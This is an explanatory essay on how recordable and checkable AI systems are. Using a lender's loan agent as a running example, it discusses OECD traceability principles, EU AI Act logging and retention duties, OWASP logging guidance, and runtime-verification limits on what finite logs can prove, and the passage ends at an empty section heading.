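# Monitorability of AI systems: what has to be recorded, and what the records can show

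## What it means for an AI system to be monitorable

An AI system is monitorable if people can establish, from records they can access, what the system did and whether it met given requirements. The records may cover its training data, the choices developers made while building it, the steps it took on a particular occasion, or the text, scores and decisions it produced. Software engineers kept such records long before the current generation of AI, but AI makes them more necessary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI outputs as typically non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different behaviour. Running a system again may therefore reveal little about what it did on an earlier occasion.

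Suppose a lender uses an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. For each application, the agent retrieves the applicant's credit file, passes figures from it to a scoring tool, receives a score and drafts a decision with reasons. A loan officer then approves the draft or sends it back. An applicant who is turned down complains that the lender had her income wrong. The mistake may be in the credit file, in the figure the agent copied from it, or in the scoring tool. It is also possible that the draft did not reflect the score, or that the officer approved it without reading it. The applicant would get the same letter in all five cases, so an investigator needs the log (a time-ordered record of events, written while the system runs) to tell them apart. The most useful part is the trace, the linked log entries of one run, which connect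 her credit file to the call of the scoring tool that used it. The company that builds and supplies the agent (its provider) and the lender (its deployer) will usually each hold records that the other lacks.

### The OECD's sentence on traceability

Governments agreed on wording for this in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It was issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of 38 countries. By December 2023, eight more states, including Brazil, Singapore and Ukraine, had adhered to it (OECD, 2024). OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they are political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to meet. Binding duties to keep records come from legislation such as the European Union's AI Act.

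In 2019 the OECD put record-keeping under its principle of robustness, security and safety. Under that principle, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. To this end, AI actors (everyone with an active part in a system's life) should be able to trace the data a system used, the processes behind it and the "decisions made during the AI system lifecycle". The records are meant to allow "analysis of the AI system's outcomes and responses to inquiry". How far AI actors should go depends on the context and the state of the art.

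In May 2024 the OECD moved its sentence on traceability and its text on risk management to the principle of accountability, explaining that this was "the most appropriate principle" for both. It also said it had elaborated the text on both, but nearly all of the additions were to the paragraph on risk management, which gained a longer list of risks and a call for co-operation with suppliers and users. Only one substantive word changed in the traceability sentence, from "outcomes" to "outputs".

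The move matters more than the word because "to this end" now refers to a different end. In 2019, AI actors were to keep records so that systems would be safe. Since 2024, they are to keep them so that someone can answer for the system's proper functioning and its respect for the other principles, including safety. Records therefore now support safety indirectly, through the people who answer for the system. The OECD's commentary page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* still presents traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep systems robust, safe and secure, although the principle printed above the commentary no longer mentions either.

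An output is what a system itself produces, while an outcome could be anything that follows from its use, including the applicant being unable to buy a house. Read strictly, the 2024 sentence covers less than the one it replaced. But the OECD made the same change from "outcome" to "output" in its transparency principle, and since November 2023 it has defined AI systems by their capacity to generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". It seems more likely that the OECD was making its vocabulary consistent than that it meant to narrow the sentence's meaning, though its summary of the revision doesn't explain the change.

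The phrase "responses to inquiry" is harder to interpret because it can be read in two ways. It could mean that operators keep records so that they can respond when a customer, an auditor or a court asks about the system. It could also mean the system's own responses, such as a chatbot's replies to its users, with the records kept so that people can analyse those replies along with other outputs. The French version, the OECD's *Recommandation révisée du Conseil sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), has equal official standing and supports the first reading. It lists "le traitement des demandes d'information" (the handling of requests for information) as a purpose of traceability separate from the analysis of results. The first reading also makes more sense because an operator needs traceability to reply to an investigator, while a chatbot can reply to a user without it.

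The English commentary leans the same way. The OECD's page on safety refers to "analysis and inquiry into the outcomes of an AI system", so it is people who inquire into the system. The companion page, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, says that accountable organisations can explain why they took their decisions, and that they demonstrate accountability by documenting key decisions or allowing audits where justified. Monitorability still includes both kinds of record, since a lender can hardly answer a complaint about its agent without a copy of what the agent produced.

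### Monitoring, explaining and auditing

Monitoring is an activity, and monitorability is the property that makes it possible to do well. Rao and colleagues count any measurement of a system in at least partial operation as monitoring, from tracking to data collection. By that definition, a lender can do plenty of monitoring of an agent that is hardly monitorable. For example, a dashboard of average response times, refreshed every minute, is monitoring, but it doesn't help the woman with the wrong income. Another lender may keep complete traces, which make its agent easier to monitor, but leave them unopened for two years. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how developers could design AI systems to accommodate monitoring. Rao and colleagues list this question, which is about monitorability, among those still open.

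Explainability is separate from traceability, and a system can have either without the other. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) advises multinational companies that supply inputs for AI, build it or use it. It defines explainability as enabling people to understand how a system arrived at an outcome, with enough of the factors and logic that those harmed by the outcome can challenge it. Traceability is the effort to maintain a record of the provenance (the origin and handling history) of data, processes, code and other elements of development. A scoring tool with thousands of variables may keep a complete record of which file went into which version and what score came back, yet nobody can explain the score. Conversely, a lender's refusal letter may clearly state that the applicant's debts are high for her income, but nobody can check that reason because the lender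 kept no copy of the figures.

Explainability and record-keeping also have different drawbacks. The OECD warns that requiring explainability can reduce a system's accuracy, since developers may have to cut its variables down to a set small enough for people to understand. Keeping a record doesn't change the model, but it takes storage and raises privacy concerns. Transparency, in the same guidance, means telling people that AI is in use and something about how it works, which a lender could fail to do even if it recorded everything.

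Auditability is monitorability after the fact. For an auditor to check compliance and assign responsibility months after a run, enough trustworthy evidence must have survived. An engineer watching a live system needs less, since she can work from signals that vanish a second later and from a log that the lender's staff can quietly edit. Such a log will not satisfy an auditor, who has reason to want a tamper-evident one, built so that others can detect later changes. The OECD calls traceability "essential to enable the auditing of a system". Participants in NIST's workshops asked where monitoring ends and auditing begins, and practitioners have yet to agree on an answer.

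The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides accountability into auditability and answerability. Answerability requires the people who create and use a system to justify its decisions, with no gaps in the chain of human responsibility. Records can only partly support this. For example, a log can show that a loan officer approved a refusal at 10:04, but the officer still has to justify it.

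### Four kinds of record

The OECD's sentence names datasets, processes, decisions and outputs, and these correspond to four kinds of record that an operator might keep.

Records of training data describe what the system learned from. According to the OECD, traceability concerns records of the data's characteristics, such as metadata, sources and cleaning, "but not necessarily the data themselves". The provider of the scoring tool might record that it used repayment histories from four banks and dropped every applicant with a missing income, without keeping any of the histories. An investigator could infer from this record that there may be very few self-employed people in the data, because their incomes are often missing. She could not establish whether a particular person's history was included.

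Records of the development process can help explain how the system came to be as it is and who made those choices. The OECD suggests that companies document, where relevant and feasible, the complete code with its libraries, along with the parameters and computing requirements that others would need to reproduce the outputs. It also suggests documenting the system's known limitations and biases, and the plan for monitoring it, including thresholds and the behaviour developers expect. If the provider changed the scoring formula in March, the reason should be in these records. This is in some tension with the point about data, because code and parameters reproduce a particular score only for someone who also has the input figures. A lender that keeps only a description of the credit file cannot rerun the case.

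To trace the decisions taken during a run, an investigator needs to know what the system did, in what order and on what basis. The relevant entries are the file the agent retrieved, the figures it sent to the scoring tool, the score it got back and the officer's approval. Many language models also write out reasoning before they act, known as a chain of thought. An operator can store that too, though the text may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision. The OECD's phrase "decisions made during the AI system lifecycle" can cover more than the decisions taken during a run, because its lifecycle extends from planning and design, through data collection, model building, testing and deployment, to operation and retirement. The phrase can mean a developer's decision to drop incomplete histories as well as the agent's choice of a file on a given morning, and an investigator may need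 records of either.

The most obvious records are those of outputs. The OECD's guidance includes documenting how people use a model's outputs and whether an AI system generated them. For the lender, this means keeping both the agent's draft and the letter that went out, because nobody can tell from the letter alone which sentences the officer wrote.

Investigating a single complaint can require more than one kind of record. Suppose an applicant is refused, and the trace shows that the agent retrieved the right file, copied the right income, received a low score from the scoring tool and drafted a refusal that matched it. The run was without error, so the applicant's question becomes why the tool scores people like her so low. Only the records of training and development can show that. If the provider never made them, the question is undecidable from the record, meaning that nobody can answer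 it either way because a necessary field is missing.

### Why the purpose decides what to record

An operator cannot sensibly record everything, and what it should record depends on what the monitoring is for. Rao and colleagues distinguish six purposes, drawn from workshops and a literature review. The table lists the question behind each purpose, with examples of what the lender would have to record to answer it.

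| Purpose | Question | Records in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Scores, matched later with who repaid |
| Operations | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Response times, failed tool calls, outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | The draft, the officer's edits, the time she spent on it |
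| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Full text of retrieved files, access rights, every tool call |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to regulations and directives? | Reasons given to the applicant, the approver's name, the rules in force that day |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Approval rates by region and social group, over years |

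These lists have little in common. The operations team doesn't need applicants' names. The security team needs the raw text of the credit file, because an attacker could hide an instruction to the agent there and a summary might omit it. To study effects on social groups, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to, but it may have good reason not to hold that information.

Recording must also start earlier for some purposes than for others. To detect drift (a change in a system's inputs or performance after deployment), the lender needs figures from before the change. If it starts recording scores only when the complaints come in, it has no earlier scores to compare them with.

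Rao and colleagues concede that their categories overlap. An attack on the scoring tool, for instance, might first appear as a malfunction. They also report that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, which makes standard tools harder to develop. Describing a system as monitorable is therefore incomplete without specifying the purpose. The lender's agent might be fully monitorable for operations but hardly at all for compliance.

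### The claim that safety requires monitorability

In its 2019 AI principles, the OECD treats traceability as a means to robust, secure and safe systems. Its commentary is cautious, saying only that traceability "can help" people to understand outcomes, prevent future mistakes and make a system more trustworthy. One could draw a stronger claim from the principles, that safety requires monitorability. On this view, people cannot operate an AI system safely unless they can find out from records what it did and why.

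The claim that safety "requires" records needs different evidence from the claim that records "can help". One convincing counterexample would refute the stronger claim, such as a system so confined that it could do no serious harm with or without records. The weaker claim would survive that case, but it leaves open how much records help, and for which harms. Records are not enough by themselves under either claim, since a lender can hold a flawless record of a wrongful refusal and never look at it. Harms that people with records caught or repaired, and that people without them missed, would support the stronger claim if no other safeguard would have worked. Systems that ran safely without usable records would count against it.

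## What laws, standards and security guidance require to be recorded

In the European Union, binding duties to keep records of AI systems come mainly from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its record-keeping rules cover only high-risk systems. Some of these are part of products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and others serve uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification and assessing people's creditworthiness. The lender's agent assesses creditworthiness, so it counts as high-risk, and both its supplier and the lender have duties.

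*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties but did not change the wording of the articles on logs. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the resulting text. The table lists the provisions that matter most for records and when they start to apply to Annex III systems such as the lender's.

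| Provision | Duty | Retention period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers build systems that can log events automatically | None given | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 18 | Providers keep technical documentation available to authorities | Ten years from the system's market launch | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers keep the logs under their control | At least six months | 2 December 2027 |
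| Article 21 | Providers give authorities access to logs on a reasoned request | None given | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 73(6) | Providers investigate serious incidents | None given | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain decisions to the people affected | None given | 2 August 2026 |

### The duty to build systems that can log

*Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the basic rule that high-risk systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. This rule governs how providers build a system, so on its wording alone, an agent would comply even if the lender had switched off its logging function. The duties to store logs don't obviously prevent this, because they cover only logs that a system has generated. But the lender probably still has to keep logging on, because deployers must use a system as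 its instructions direct, and providers must describe in those instructions, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

The logging function must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which it has changed beyond what the provider originally assessed. The second is post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from systems in use. The third is the deployer's monitoring of how the system operates.

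None of these purposes is to help someone contest a decision. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a preprint on tracing agents' decisions to their causes, Mahale (2026) argues that all three concern the system as a whole. A provider's logs could satisfy all three without showing which of the agent's steps caused a disputed refusal. For example, daily counts of approvals and failed tool calls might show that the scoring tool had broken down in March, but not where one applicant's wrong income came from. Mahale also searched the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for relevant terms. "Traceability" appears once, in Article 12, without a definition, and "agent" and "orchestration" don't appear.

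### Why a face search, a loan and a car need different logs

Under Article 12, the level of traceability must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, much as the OECD's principle depends on the context. Lawmakers spelled out what this means for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a database of wanted people. The log must show at least:

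- when each use began and ended;
- which reference database the system checked the input against;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- who verified the result.

If the police stop the wrong person, an investigator can use these entries to find out which image matched and which database it matched against. The names of the people who verified the match matter because at least two competent people must normally confirm an identification separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The required entries cover only inputs that led to a match, so if the system failed to recognise someone in the database, the log may contain nothing about the image.

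When police use an AI system to search recorded footage, the Act requires records in addition to the system's log. Officers must document each use in the relevant police file, and deployers must send annual reports on their use of such systems to the market surveillance and data protection authorities.

There is no comparable list for credit scoring or, as Mahale points out, for any other use in Annex III. The four biometric entries would record when the lender's agent ran and who approved its draft. They would omit the most important information about a loan, which is the income figure the agent sent to the scoring tool, the version of the scoring formula and the score that came back. The lender's provider has to decide from the three general purposes whether to log any of these.

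An automated car needs different records. After a crash, an investigator would want to know whether the driver or the system was steering, and what the sensors registered in the last seconds. Timing to a fraction of a second could decide the case, but it hardly matters for a loan decision. EU lawmakers left such records to vehicle law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to the group of products that includes cars, and Article 12 is not one of them. In 2026 the European Union moved machinery into the same group and empowered the Commission to write the Act's requirements into the machinery rules.

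For products that remain fully under the Act, the Commission may also limit the logging duties where a sector's own law protects people at least as well. It must specify by 2 August 2027 which systems and duties this covers. The standard for an appropriate log will therefore depend partly on decisions the Commission has not yet made.

### Six months of logs, ten years of documentation

Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Mahale calculates that the documentation can therefore be kept twenty times as long as the logs of what the system did.

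The documentation covers how the provider designed the system, including how the software components build on each other. The provider's quality management system must also have written procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering and retaining data. These records describe development and training, so two years after a refusal, an investigator could use them to establish that the agent always passes income figures to the scoring tool, but not which figure it passed in the applicant's case. If the applicant was refused in January and complains in August, the log may already have been deleted.

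Six months is a minimum, however, and is hardly appropriate for a lender whose customers often dispute decisions later than that. A lender that is a financial institution subject to EU requirements on internal governance keeps its logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, and it meets the Act's monitoring duty by complying with that law's governance rules. This may well mean longer retention periods, but Mahale cautions that those records were not designed to show which step of an agent caused a decision.

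The Act also requires providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In the loan case, the lender may hold the officer's approval, the agent's provider the record of tool calls, and a separate company the logs of the scoring tool. Each could comply without anyone holding the whole trace. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its obligations, and a provider could use that agreement to obtain the scoring company's logs. Suppliers who offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

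A lender also becomes the provider in law if it puts its own name on a high-risk agent, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant to assessing credit. The original supplier must then give the lender technical documentation and describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the supplier clearly specified that customers were not to turn the system into a high-risk one. A lender that builds its agent from an ordinary office assistant may therefore be responsible for logging steps it cannot observe.

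Since the 2026 amendment, providers and deployers may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first, but their records must explain why they needed it. A later auditor could read the justification for a bias test without being able to repeat the test on the same data.

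### What authorities and applicants can demand

Under Article 21, a competent authority can ask a provider for the automatically generated logs under the provider's control, if it gives reasons. The authority must treat the logs as confidential. Mahale writes that this power is weakened because, outside biometric identification, the provider decides how detailed the log is. An inspector who asks for the loan agent's log might receive only six months of timestamps and error codes, if that is all the provider recorded.

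According to Osborne Clarke's text, providers must also give authorities any information needed to show that a system conforms to the Act. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The European Union has also given the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, the power to order operators under its supervision to retain data and documents, which can prevent deletion but can't recover fields that were never logged.

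An order to preserve evidence would be most useful after a serious incident. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A single wrong income figure would probably not qualify, but a scoring tool that systematically rejected applicants from one ethnic group might. If providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73(9), as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires them to notify only breaches of fundamental rights. These providers would therefore still have to report the discrimination case.

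After reporting, Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. If it retrained the scoring tool overnight, for example, the rejections might be impossible to reproduce. Mahale calls this the closest the Act comes to a duty to find out what caused a failure, but notes that it specifies no record for investigators to work from. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives accountability and early detection of risks as aims of the reporting duty. Both are harder to achieve if the relevant log expires before the investigation begins.

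Article 86 gives the applicant the right to obtain from the lender "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

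The explanation could help her find a mistake. The lender might reply that an agent drafted the refusal, that a loan officer approved it, and that the main reason was the size of her debts relative to a monthly income of €1,900. If she earns €2,900, she can see the error immediately. But she can't demand an account of how the wrong figure got there. Mahale reads the right as covering the system's role and the substance of the decision, but not how the system produced its output. She also has to ask the lender, because the provider has no duty to her under this article, even though it knows the agent best.

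If the lender kept neither the agent's draft nor the officer's edits, it can describe how refusals usually happen but not how much the agent contributed to this one.

### Rights that took effect before the records

Articles 73 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026. The duties to log, keep logs and show them to authorities will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. (For high-risk systems in Annex I products, the date is 2 August 2028.) Mahale concludes that, for about sixteen months, people have a right to an explanation and providers have a duty to investigate, but the Act does not require anyone to have kept the logs that an explanation or investigation would need.

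People may not yet be able to rely on that right, even though the dates suggest they can. Articles 73 and 86 both concern high-risk systems, but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the part of the Act that the European Union postponed. The amended Article 111(2), on older systems, raises a further doubt. If a high-risk system went on the market before the postponed chapter starts to apply on 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this would exempt a loan agent launched in 2026 from everything except the Act's outright prohibitions. The applicant could not use Article 86 against the lender until the agent's design had changed significantly after the chapter began to apply.

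A court might reject that literal reading, because Article 86 would then formally apply for sixteen months but cover almost nothing. The article also identifies the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, which could be enough without the classification rule. But the text gives the literal reading some support, since the exemption refers to "this Regulation" as a whole and not only to the postponed duties.

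The exemption affects logging for much longer than the delay does. A lender could put an agent into service in November 2027 and never have to keep a log under the Act, if nobody significantly changes the agent's design. Providers update language models frequently, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

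### A logging standard still in draft

The European Union gave the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A standard could therefore specify the log content that Article 12 leaves open.

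In June 2025, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in a request known as M/613. Its 32-word specification for record-keeping, which Mahale quotes in full, requires the standards to cover all the elements in Article 12 but doesn't add any log content. The request therefore refers back to the Act for details that the Act leaves to a standard. Several other parts of the request are worded the same way, so the Commission doesn't seem to have singled out logging.

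The resulting draft is prEN 18229-1, the logging part of a planned framework on trustworthy AI. Mahale, citing the standards committee's secretariat, reports that it was in public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment, until 20 August 2026. As of his preprint of 9 September, he had found no harmonised standard under the Act in the Official Journal, so apparently no provider could claim the presumption yet. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

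Mahale treats drafts at this stage as non-public and doesn't claim to know what the standard will require. The standard could contain a detailed list of log entries, and many providers would then have good reason to follow it. Following it would still be voluntary, because the Act allows providers to show compliance without using harmonised standards.

### Security guidance on the content of logs

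Security engineers keep logs largely to detect and investigate attacks, but a log full of personal data is itself worth stealing. The AI Security Verification Standard from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, addresses both concerns, and testers can use it to check an application clause by clause. Its chapter *C13 Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection* is more specific than Article 12 about what a log should contain and what it should leave out.

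At the lowest of the standard's three levels, developers log metadata about each interaction, such as the time, identifiers for the user and session, the versions of the model and its standing instructions, a confidence score and the safety filters' decisions. By default, they do not log the text of the prompt or the response. They also log a hash of the input, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can read the text back from the hash.

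A clause at the second level allows the log to include full text only when a security-relevant event occurs or when explicit user consent and a documented legal basis require it. One such event is a suspected prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker has hidden in material the model reads).

Probably nothing would flag an income figure that the agent copied wrongly, because the error is not an attack. If the lender follows these clauses, the log will show that the agent processed something at 10:02 with a particular model version, but not the figure. An investigator can use the hash to confirm what text went to the model only if the lender still has that exact text. Otherwise, the log isn't enough to answer her question. A sensible lender would keep the credit file and the draft letter in its ordinary loan records and link them to the security log with an identifier.

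The chapter requires more protection for logs than the Act's logging article, Article 12. Developers must encrypt stored logs, control access to them and mask sensitive data before recording it. At the second level, they must also protect the log's integrity, for instance with cryptographic signatures or storage that accepts new entries but no changes. Article 12 does not require integrity protection, so a provider could comply with it using a log that its own staff can edit unnoticed. The second level also requires a common structure for entries, with at least a model identifier, the provider's name, the type of operation and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This makes it easier to combine logs from several companies, although these fields give little information about why an agent took a step.

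Parts of the chapter seem to conflict with its caution about content. At the third level, systems must detect attacks spread over several turns of a conversation in which no single turn looks malicious, and this requires analyzing the whole conversation. Developers could do that live and then discard the text, which would protect users but leave a later investigator with only the alert. Another third-level clause requires an explicit chain of approval, with an audit trail, for security-critical actions that an agent takes on its own initiative.

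Guidance for agents tends to recommend recording more content. Google's published approach to securing agents includes logging inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. Google also warns that attackers may target these logs. OpenAI has proposed a ledger that lets users audit an agent's actions without approving every step in advance. Either record would probably contain the income figure that the OWASP default leaves out. The OECD's due diligence guidance is broader but less specific about individual runs, because most of the documentation it suggests concerns development, from code and parameters to the monitoring plan. To satisfy all of these, a lender would have to keep several records and give different people access to each.

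### Who should decide what a log contains

EU lawmakers have so far left the content of most logs to providers, for good reasons. A single list of fields would poorly suit systems as different as the face search, the loan and the car. A list in legislation also becomes outdated. If lawmakers had written one for credit scoring in 2024, using the vocabulary of the rest of the Act, it might have required the input and the score but not the tool calls in between. Every required field costs money to store and adds to the personal data that an intruder could steal, which is the concern behind OWASP's default. The European Union has already acknowledged that complying with the Act is more burdensome than it expected.

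One argument for prescribing a minimum is that a provider that chooses what to log also chooses the evidence an authority may later use against it, which gives it an incentive to record less. Even an honest provider may choose badly, because engineers naturally log what helps them fix faults, and that may have little to do with what a rejected applicant needs to contest the decision. Without a minimum, it is also hard for an inspector to show that a sparse log breaks the law, because the provider can reply that it considered the log appropriate to the system's purpose.

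A minimum would also help where several organisations hold parts of the same trace. The lender, the agent's provider and the scoring company can each keep a careful log, but without a shared identifier for the application, an investigator may be unable to tell which score belonged to which draft.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* would extend the required record to the people involved, with a minimum trace for work that people and AI systems do together. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised, and that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors doesn't capture these. In the loan case, such a log shows that the officer pressed "approve", but not whether she had opened the credit file. The paper also calls such logs insufficient for compliance with Article 12. That is harder to accept,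 because Article 12 sets purposes for logging and names no human interactions outside biometric identification. The argument is stronger as a proposal for what the law should require.

AI systems vary too much for one list to suit them all, but each use could have its own. Article 12(3) is already such a list, with only four items. One for credit decisions could be nearly as short: the source and version of the applicant's data, the figures sent to the scoring tool, the score and the formula's version, the agent's draft, and the officer who approved it, all under one identifier. Providers could still log more. The list would require someone to keep the figures sent to the scoring tool, which neither Article 12 nor OWASP's default does, but it would not settle whether they belong in the agent's log or the lender's loan file.

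## What can in principle be decided from a record

Even the most detailed log cannot settle some questions. Computer scientists who study runtime verification have worked out which ones. Runtime verification checks a run of a system against a precisely stated rule, either live or from a recording. It relies only on observable events, so it suits systems whose inner workings nobody can fully describe, including agents built on language models.

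### When a record settles a rule

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, treat a rule as the set of all runs that keep it. A run may go on for ever, but a record of it is always finite, so it shows only how the run began. They allow three verdicts on such a record:

- true, if the run keeps the rule however it continues;
- false, if the run breaks the rule however it continues;
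- inconclusive, if it could still go either way.

A record with the verdict true is a good prefix, and one with the verdict false is a bad prefix. An inconclusive record is an ugly prefix if no further record of the run could ever lead to a verdict. In symbols, let *L* be the set of infinite runs that keep the rule, and *u* a finite record. Then *u* is good if *uw* is in *L* for every infinite continuation *w*, and bad if *uw* is outside *L* for every *w*. It is ugly if no finite continuation *v* makes *uv* good or bad. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, which means that after any finite record, some continuation would settle it. (In this field, the word describes rules rather than systems.)

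The idea goes back to the computer scientists Pnueli and Zaks, who defined monitorability for a rule together with one particular record. Bauer and colleagues extend the requirement to every record. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out that the definition could instead require only one record from which a verdict is possible, and that this seems closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended.

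The choice of definition matters for a rule like one in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026). Applied to the loan agent, the rule would require it either to check the applicant's identity at its second step or to keep returning to identity checks for ever. If the second entry in the log is an identity check, the agent has kept the rule. If it isn't, no finite record can show whether the agent has kept the rule, because it could always do another check later or never do one again. The rule is therefore monitorable if one promising record is enough, but not under the stricter definition of Bauer and colleagues.

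Even the stricter definition guarantees little, because the continuation that would settle a rule may never happen. Aceto and colleagues therefore rank rules by what a monitor can guarantee about them. The lowest level requires only that a monitor never give a wrong verdict. Every rule qualifies, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong. The highest level requires the right verdict on every run, and only trivial rules qualify, those that all runs keep or all runs break. This is because a system might stop before its first event, and the monitor can't distinguish stopping from pausing. To give a verdict on every run, it must give one before anything has happened, and because verdicts are final, that verdict applies to all runs.

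### Unapproved payments and unanswered requests

Suppose the lender also lets its agent pay out loans, on condition that it never makes a payment without an officer's approval. One unapproved payment shows that the agent has broken this rule, whatever it does later, but even a thousand approved payments don't confirm the rule, because the next one could break it. Aceto and colleagues describe this as typical of safety properties, which require that bad things never happen. A finite record can show that a system has violated such a rule, but generally can't show that the system satisfies it. The rule is still monitorable, because after any clean record an unapproved payment could still occur and show that the agent had broken it.

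The lender can confirm or refute the rule if it checks each loan separately. "No payment on this loan until an officer approves it" is confirmed if the approval comes first and refuted if the payment does. Bauer and colleagues use a rule of the same form for software, that nothing bad happens before a program calls its initialisation function.

A finite record can neither confirm nor refute the rule that the lender eventually answers every request. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives almost the same rule as an example of an unmonitorable one. The lender may still answer any open request, and it may never answer a future one, so every record could continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it. The same is true of every finite extension of the record, which makes every record an ugly prefix.

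If the lender must instead answer within 30 days, a request still open on the 31st day shows that the lender broke the rule. The lender can also confirm that it answered a particular request in time, but it still cannot confirm that it will answer all future requests in time.

Because of the deadline, the record must also include the time of each event. Bauer and colleagues extend their method to events with timestamps, and they caution against measuring time by counting entries. Three entries may span a second or a month, depending on how busy the system is. A missed deadline is the absence of an event, so no log entry marks the moment it passes, and a live monitor needs its own clock to detect it.

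Many of these difficulties arise because the run could still continue, but by the time someone investigates a past decision, it has often ended. Aceto and colleagues note that all rules about finite runs are monitorable if the monitor can observe where the run ends. Once the lender has closed an application, an investigator can check whether any payment on it lacked approval and whether any request went unanswered. But the log has to record this closure, because if the last entry is simply from 10:04, the run may have ended then or the logging may have failed.

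Some researchers use provisional verdicts for systems that are still running. A monitor might report that an agent is currently following the rule against unapproved payments, then withdraw that verdict after the first violation. Monitors can give a provisional verdict on any rule, including the rule that requests must eventually be answered, but for some rules they can never give a final one. A "no unapproved payments" status on a compliance dashboard is a provisional verdict.

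### Equal treatment needs more than one run

A single run cannot show that a lender treats ethnic groups unequally. Rules that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. One example in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) is non-interference, a security rule under which secret inputs must not affect what outsiders can see. A rule that two applicants who differ only in ethnicity must get the same score can have the same form, with ethnicity in place of the secret.

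Two runs can show that this rule has been broken, but no number of runs can confirm that it will hold for future applicants. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) extends the earlier definition from a single record to a finite set of records. A rule is monitorable if every set of records the monitor may have seen can be extended to one that would show whether the rule holds or is broken.

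*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor for rules about single runs can typically discard each run after evaluating it, while a monitor for hyperproperties, which compare runs, must store the runs seen so far and check the growing set repeatedly. With 10,000 applications, there are almost 50 million pairs to compare, even if the monitor skips the reverse of each comparison. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* uses such symmetries to reduce the work. The runs must still be available, so a lender that deletes its logs after six months can compare a new applicant only with those from the previous six months.

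Equal treatment can also mean that groups have similar approval rates. A single pair of applicants cannot refute a rule about rates. If the rule has no fixed period, no finite record can settle whether it holds, because later decisions could always widen or close the gap. As with the unanswered requests, a time limit helps. If the rule covers all applications decided in 2026, the lender can check at the end of the year whether it was met, provided it recorded each applicant's group.

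### What a particular observer can see

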